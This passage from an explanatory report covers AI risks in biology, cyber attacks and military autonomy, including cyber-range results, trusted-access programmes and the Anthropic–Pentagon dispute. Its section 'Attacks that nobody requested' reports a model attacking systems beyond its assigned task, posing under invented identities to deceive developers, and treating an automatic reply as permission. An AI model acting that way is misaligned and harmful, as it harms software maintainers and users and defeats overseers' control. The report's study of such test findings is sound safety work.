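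This was a single question with a single judge, but it illustrates a weakness of precautions that only one company takes. The refusal inconvenienced a scientist working on diagnosis and would hardly have slowed an attacker, who could have used the same open-weight models.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. The model still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Since these most sensitive subjects remain blocked, the size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks did not protect anyone.

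### Biological design tools

A chatbot mostly helps people do what biologists already know how to do, whereas a biological design tool can propose something new. The design tool's dangers are therefore closer to CB-2 than to CB-1.

In 2025, King and colleagues used genome models named Evo to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on a small, well-studied phage, made about 300 of the designs, and found that 16 worked (Hindustan Times, *Silicon meets DNA*). The new viruses killed *E. coli*, and a mixture of them overcame resistance in strains that the original phage could not infect. Doctors could use such mixtures against infections that no longer respond to antibiotics. Brian Hie of Stanford, who worked on the project, told the New York Times that newer versions of the models can produce proteins that might help fight cancer, but could also produce novel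 toxins.

A virus that infects people would be far more complicated to design than this phage, which has one of the smallest genomes known. The team could also test hundreds of phage designs cheaply and safely, and about 95% of them failed. Someone designing a human virus could not test so freely. Still, only months earlier, the US National Academies had concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that available tools could design single molecules such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. The phage work doesn't refute this, since King and colleagues started from an existing virus, but it brought AI tools closer to that ability within months. The Academies also stressed that good data on what makes viruses dangerous are scarce, and that a design is harmless until someone makes it.

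The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model performs badly on such viruses as a result. This is a rare safeguard that works before release and does not depend on refusing requests. But the model's weights are open, so someone with the skill and the missing genomes could train the model on them. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 less useful to people who develop vaccines against those viruses.

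DNA suppliers provide another safeguard by screening orders with software. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer, and had tested the screening software on them. The software missed many of the variants because it looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Wittmann and colleagues made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. They told suppliers about the problem before publishing it, which allowed time for a response. In November 2026 the United States also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

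Hardly any biological AI tools get the scrutiny that Anthropic and OpenAI give their chatbots. The survey that found safeguards on only 3% of these tools did not count tests before release, but a developer who added no safeguards probably didn't test for misuse either. Many of the tools come from small university groups with no safety staff, who publish the tool with the paper, as academics are expected to. The frameworks and bills aimed at the largest general-purpose models mostly don't cover these tools. Computing thresholds such as 10^26 operations would also miss them, because a fairly small model trained on the right biological data can be highly capable.

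Some developers withhold parts of a tool. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute explains that this might not be enough, because restricting access to the original does little if an agent can rebuild the tool from its published description. The institute and SecureBio have built a test of whether agents can do this. For the few tools with a serious potential for misuse, researchers may therefore need to decide what to withhold before they write up their methods, when hardly anyone outside the group knows the tool exists.

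### How well established the benefits are

Claims about benefits should be tested with the same questions as claims about harm: what did people achieve with AI that they could not have without it, and did anyone measure it outside a computer?

The evidence is patchy by that standard. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The studies of novices found much the same pattern.

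OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks produced one of the better-documented benefits when they connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it helped design more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins cheaply. The cost of a standard test protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, found that people chose the problem and set the limits. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools, but they switched to better DNA and cell extracts at the same time. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the 40% reduction was due to GPT-5.

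The enzyme discovery of September 2026 has the same problem. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic credited Claude with a part in the discovery. A group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzyme system may be just as valuable either way, but Claude's contribution was small if the group would soon have published the discovery anyway.

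The evidence on medicines is better because they have to pass trials in people. In *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. AI identified the biological target and designed the molecule. The 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients and the trial mainly tested safety. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of such drugs succeeded in the first phase of trials, well above the industry average. About 40% succeeded in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, but it is based on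 few drugs.

The clearest success in vaccines is a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022. Scientists at the University of Washington had designed it on a computer, mostly with methods that predate modern AI. In detection, the startup Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired report relayed by Homeland Security Newswire. Britain is funding more work of this kind through its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

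Benefits and harms both depend on laboratory work, but the need for that work holds back attackers more than researchers. A pharmaceutical company can use good advice immediately because it already has trained staff, equipment and suppliers, which a would-be attacker usually lacks. The benefits are therefore likely to grow sooner than the harm from novices. This is less reassuring about states and well-funded groups, which also have laboratories and do not need a drug regulator's approval.

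Some medical benefits don't depend on the dangerous capabilities. Designing a drug for scarred lungs requires no knowledge of how viruses spread, so a developer can block advice on transmission with little disruption to most of medicine. Vaccine researchers are the exception, because their work overlaps most with an attacker's. A rule that blocks public access to virology assistance therefore needs a quick way for these researchers to prove who they are and get access.

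## What the evidence shows about cyber attacks

The evidence on cyber attacks is more direct than the evidence on biology, because researchers can let an AI system carry out an entire attack on a network built for the purpose but can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen. It is still unclear how often such attacks would succeed against well-defended organisations, and whether defenders gain as much from the same models as attackers do.

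### What a cyber range tests

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. To test the whole sequence, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network with its own computers, accounts and passwords. They give the model a starting point and a goal, then record how far it gets.

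Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, from surveying its network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. The simulation is easier than attacking many real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, common security tools are missing, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts.

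Alerts carry no penalty on a range, so a model can try again after it fails. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three. In a company with a good security team, the first failure may raise the alarm and prevent a second attempt. The results are therefore a better guide to the danger for a small firm with nobody watching its network than for a large bank.

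### Results from April to December

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges. A developer that bases a release decision on tests of one version may therefore need to test again before updating the model, even if the name stays the same.

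AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models found their own way in.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
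| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's Zero Energy cyber range represents a company doing sensitive research. The models had to obtain an encoded copy of the administrator's password for the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 a run, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, a criminal could attack 100 networks for less than $17,000.

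AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models have repeatedly improved faster than AISI estimated. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

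The Zero Energy result has several limitations. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to attacks, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. They still had no login credentials, but the test doesn't show that they could have reached those systems without the mistake.

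The network had a serious router mistake even though specialists had designed it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review its security architecture. Many real networks are older, larger and less carefully built. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both judgments seem reasonable.

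Irregular, a company that tests models' attacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100% on a set of short tasks, but success at avoiding detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. If that pattern holds, good monitoring will remain useful even as models get better at breaking in.

Monitoring would have to be fast, though. AI models achieved all eight attack objectives that the American contractor Booz Allen set them against a laboratory copy of a factory, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control systems in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route.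 They mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own communication protocols, so a factory owner could close some of those routes without waiting for new flaws to be discovered.

### The argument for trusted access

Trusted access can give vetted defenders a head start. They search the software they maintain for flaws, fix the ones they find, and send the fixes to users. By the time attackers have an equally good model, many of the flaws it could have found no longer exist.

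The argument holds only if attackers do not obtain the model, or one just as good, during the head start, defenders find many of the same flaws that attackers would find, and users install the repairs. If software contains so many flaws that each search turns up different ones, repairing a thousand of them may hardly slow an attacker.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can read source code that attackers may not have, and one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. A defender can also correct its own configuration errors without waiting for a software company. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes asking models to look for such errors in the cloud systems AISI uses for research.

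The technology writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), is less hopeful. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further the more computing it used, and Breunig concluded that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. This is a serious problem for a small company with custom software. It is a smaller problem for software that thousands of companies share, because they can split the cost of searching for flaws, while each group of attackers has to pay for its own search.

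### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it chose not to make the model generally available. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which Epoch AI describes as an initiative of more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software.

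Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, and governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI had early access to the model and could compare it with earlier models on tests it had run since 2023. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's results confirmed that the model was a real advance, but they couldn't show whether it could successfully attack a well-defended company.

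Anthropic's lead was short. By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the April version of Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch didn't cause a catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because GPT-5.5 had been available for only a short time when the sceptics made this argument, its safeguards may have stopped some attacks, and criminals may need months to learn what a new tool can do.

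The comparison with GPT-5.5 also doesn't show that withholding Mythos Preview was pointless. An equally capable model with safeguards is less useful to an attacker than one without them, so the defenders' head start arguably lasts until someone publishes a similarly capable open-weight model. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, which would have given the Glasswing partners until some time between August and November 2026. The project's success depends more on how much they repaired in that time than on how many flaws they found.

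### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its most dangerous functions. In August 2026, after concluding that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements. It also began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser.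 While working on these, Astra found and exploited two more flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra created a web page that ran commands on the computer of anyone who opened it, and separately found a way to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

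Irregular's findings were more mixed. On a benchmark of real software and devices, Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither completed any in the hardest group. Irregular didn't see Astra succeed against any "fully hardened" target, though OpenAI and Irregular may have different standards for what counts as hardened. Because the evidence was this close to the threshold, OpenAI was right to apply the stricter safeguards.

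OpenAI released Astra to the public with those safeguards on. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered high-risk. It warned that its monitors might also slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

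### Attacks that nobody requested

Later in September, AISI reported that in tests before its release, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task. Trusted access does little to address this problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the experiment, which took place entirely in simulation with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

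Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The attacks still occurred occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. But Astra may have recognised that the environment was simulated, so its behaviour on real systems could differ.

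OpenAI had reported much better results from its own tests. These used hard tasks like those in the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and checked whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings.

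OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be correct. OpenAI tested for a failure it knew about, and Astra avoided that failure but behaved badly in a different situation. Vetting users doesn't solve this problem, because the user may be an honest defender who asked for a legitimate security test. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may be needed in addition to the standard safeguards, which are designed to block cyber attacks.

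### Why repair may limit the benefit

OpenAI and Irregular both said they were reporting the flaws Astra had found to the people responsible for the software. Finding a flaw protects users only after a maintainer has confirmed the report, written a fix that doesn't break anything else, tested it and published it, and the users have installed it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. That is unsurprising so soon after their discovery, but it shows that a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them.

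Installation can take even longer. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix, and it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. A hospital can't easily do that with a scanner that must be recertified after each change, or with equipment whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The NCSC recommends replacing or disconnecting internet-facing systems that nobody can update, scan or monitor.

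Here is an invented example of how repair limits the benefit. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws that an attacker's model would find, and users install repairs for a quarter of those:

| Flaws defenders find | Repairs users install | Flaws closed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% |

A model that finds every flaw raises the share of flaws closed from 20% to only 25%, whereas better installation raises it to 60%. Even 60% may not protect a network with many weaknesses. If an attacker could get in through any one of ten flaws, and each has an independent 60% chance of being closed, there is a 99% chance that at least one is open. This is why the NCSC also recommends monitoring, tested backups and disconnecting whatever doesn't need the internet.

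AI can speed up some of this work by sorting reports, writing repairs and testing them. It can also send volunteer maintainers more reports than they can read. A trusted access programme would therefore probably do more good if it paid people to check and install repairs as well as giving them the model. It should also publish how many of the flaws it found have been fixed and how long each took to fix, because the number of flaws found is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

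### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers already use commercial models. In the intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, its models carried out most of the operation. In May 2026, the security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The model identified a system for managing water supplies as a possible route to industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment, and the AI did not devise a new way to exploit a flaw. It mainly reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed.

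The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November left millions of people unable to use many of its online benefit services, and some were still down on the fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible when TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported the outage.

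"AI-assisted" covers everything from a criminal who asks a chatbot to improve an email to an agent that runs the whole attack, so it is hard to tell from a list of such incidents how much harm AI added. Investigators can also miss AI's role, because a damaged network may contain no sign of which tools the attacker used. A developer can search the records of a hosted model, but nobody keeps central records for open-weight models. Over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, but that doesn't prove AI had no part in them.

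The benefits are just as hard to count, because an attack that fails against repaired software usually leaves nothing to report. The published evidence clearly shows that models have become much better at attacking and that defenders use them to find more flaws, but it doesn't show which side has gained more so far.

### Who gets vetted

One objection to trusted access is that it favours large companies and allied governments. The small clinics that most need help are unlikely to apply, and might not have the staff to use the model if accepted. Strict safeguards can also hinder a capable defender in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

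Supporters can reply that the clinic benefits without applying, because large companies maintain its operating system and browser, and automatic updates deliver the repairs. This is a good reply for common software, but those updates don't fix the clinic's own configuration errors or an appointment system that a local contractor wrote ten years ago. Developers could cover some of that gap by vetting security firms that look after many small clients, and by approving known defenders in advance so that they don't have to apply during an attack.

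The problem with allied governments is harder to solve. Britain learned early what Mythos Preview could do because AISI had access, while most countries had to rely on what others chose to publish. A government with early access might also keep a flaw secret and use it for espionage. The same concern applies to the trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. A developer could require every user of the programme to report flaws promptly to the software's maintainers, but it would struggle to enforce this against an intelligence agency. Countries outside the programme still receive the fixes that others publish, but they have to trust that nothing important was held back.

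### When safeguards fail

The other main objection is that attackers will get around the restrictions. If Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests, someone who makes ten independent requests has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. An attacker could also steal a vetted user's account or, like the government hackers in the cyber harm estimate, pose as a legitimate customer.

A completed attack takes more than one answer from the model, however. Refusals are only one layer of defence, and someone who keeps trying may lose the account. OpenAI cited this kind of protection after the Zero Energy result, when GPT-6.2 Astra had been on public sale for two weeks. It replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public version had stricter safeguards, and that wider access required further vetting. The reply is fair, but a test with the safeguards off doesn't measure how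 well they work. The public needs a comparable test in which skilled attackers spend weeks trying to get the public version to break into a range.

Safeguards on a closed model also matter only until attackers can get an equally capable model without them. The NCSC expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Once those exist, attackers won't need to trick OpenAI's filters, and organisations' security will depend on which flaws they have already fixed.

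## AI in weapons and nuclear command

Most countries have promised by treaty to judge every new weapon before they use it, whether or not it contains AI. No comparable treaty covers models that find software flaws or design genomes. Weapons reviews are therefore a useful guide to how such a legal duty works and how well it applies to AI.

### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state studies the weapon, so the state can't wait until the weapon reaches its troops.

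Reviewers under Article 36 check whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They also check whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at military targets and spare civilians. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, because soldiers could use almost any weapon illegally. The review determines only whether the weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon may still do more harm than good.

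Autonomous weapons make the review harder. A commander who orders an artillery strike must decide whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, so the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The reviewers must therefore predict, perhaps years in advance, how the weapon will behave in places they have never seen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that these weapons' effects are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

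States publish few of these reviews, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a state has fulfilled its duty to conduct them. Article 36 doesn't require publication, and an enemy could learn from a thorough review what the weapon can do and when it fails. Governments also don't want critics to see their own lawyers' doubts. Only a minority of the parties appear to have a standing review procedure, and no international body checks the reviews' conclusions.

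### The Pentagon's two reviews

The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it reviews the legality of weapons under its own rules and has published a special procedure for autonomous ones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is put into operational use.

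| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Trials have shown that the controls, training and doctrine achieve this |
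| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Tests | The developer has a plan for them | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

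Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After changes to the software, they must check that critical safety features still work. In some ways, this process is stricter than any AI company's framework, because officials can stop a weapon before development begins and the developer doesn't make the final decision.

Like most of those frameworks, though, the directive contains no figure for acceptable risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while completing the mission. It assigns one official to oversee work on minimum standards of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

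The senior reviews don't apply to:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, with an operator supervising;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any software that isn't part of a weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive a weapon's required senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since added notification requirements for these waivers to federal law, according to AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

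The directive has never required a human in the loop, though people often assume it does, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It is unclear how much the procedure has restrained anyone. In 2019, seven years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). When asked in 2023, the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The lack of reviews could mean that the procedure deterred people from proposing dangerous weapons, or that nearly everything they proposed was exempt.

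On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by late November.

### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

Unlike a missile, which has one job and rarely changes, a general-purpose model has no fixed job, and its developer may replace it several times a year. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from those officials approved. Every retrained model has different parameters, but nobody has settled how much its behaviour must change to count as a substantial difference. The developer can't assume that the change is small, as the two versions of Mythos Preview showed.

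If a supplier updates its model every month and a full review takes four months, each version will be four updates behind by the time officials approve it. They could keep the approved version unchanged, which is the safer choice for a weapon but means going without fixes as well as new abilities. Or they could allow small updates after a standard set of tests, which would catch only the failures that someone had thought to test for.

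Unlisted uses are a more serious problem than updates. An analyst might start by asking a model to summarise reports, then ask it to rank buildings by military value, and then send the list to an artillery unit, all without anyone buying a new weapon. Even if officials treated the ranking software as part of a weapon, the directive classes systems that find and prioritise targets as semi-autonomous as long as an operator makes the final selection. Such systems are exempt from the senior reviews even if the operator has only a minute to check the list. *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of this work under review, but the exemption would remain unless the Pentagon also changed it.

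The department's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. That is a good rule for general-purpose models, because the Pentagon could approve a model for summarising reports and require a separate approval before the same model ranks targets.

The Pentagon has been moving towards broader use of AI. It now wants suppliers to accept that the military may deploy their models for "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Nobody can test a model for every lawful use. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. In the new text, the military expects a shift from systems in which people start actions to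 ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current systems, so the reply is compatible with what the doctrine says about future ones.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

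The demand for unrestricted use led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

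The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers shouldn't dictate how the military operates. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei agrees that the military must make operational decisions, but says Anthropic's two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He argues that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted access.

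Talks collapsed, and in late February and March 2026 the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon had issued the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached conflicting results.

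Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and, according to the petition, held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

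In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Until the full court decides, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

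The courts are deciding whether the government could punish Anthropic, not whether the company's two limits were right. The limit on autonomous weapons rests partly on a factual claim about reliability, which the Pentagon could test with the trials its own directive requires. No trial can settle how much surveillance a democracy should allow. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should decide this, because otherwise people's privacy depends on closed negotiations between a company and the military. That seems right, and it applies to weapons too, because a limit in one supplier's contract does little if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a supplier that accepts its terms.

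### What autonomy could improve

The case for AI weapons is strongest in defence against drones. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. If 60 drones reach a base within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only 12 shots, and 48 drones get through. An automatic defence could engage all 60. Mistakes are also less likely to kill anyone if the weapon shoots only at small unmanned aircraft, although falling debris and misidentified aeroplanes remain dangers.

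Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons. If soldiers are dying while a simple defensive weapon waits for approval, faster approval could save lives, as it could for a medicine.

Supporters also expect fewer mistakes. A machine doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful, and it can hold its fire because its own survival matters less. These advantages are plausible, but there is little public evidence that autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than people with comparable weapons do. A software error can also be repeated across a thousand drones before anyone notices. To show a benefit, an army would need to compare the two in the same situations, including ones with surrendering soldiers and civilians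 who behave unexpectedly.

### The case for a ban and the talks in Geneva

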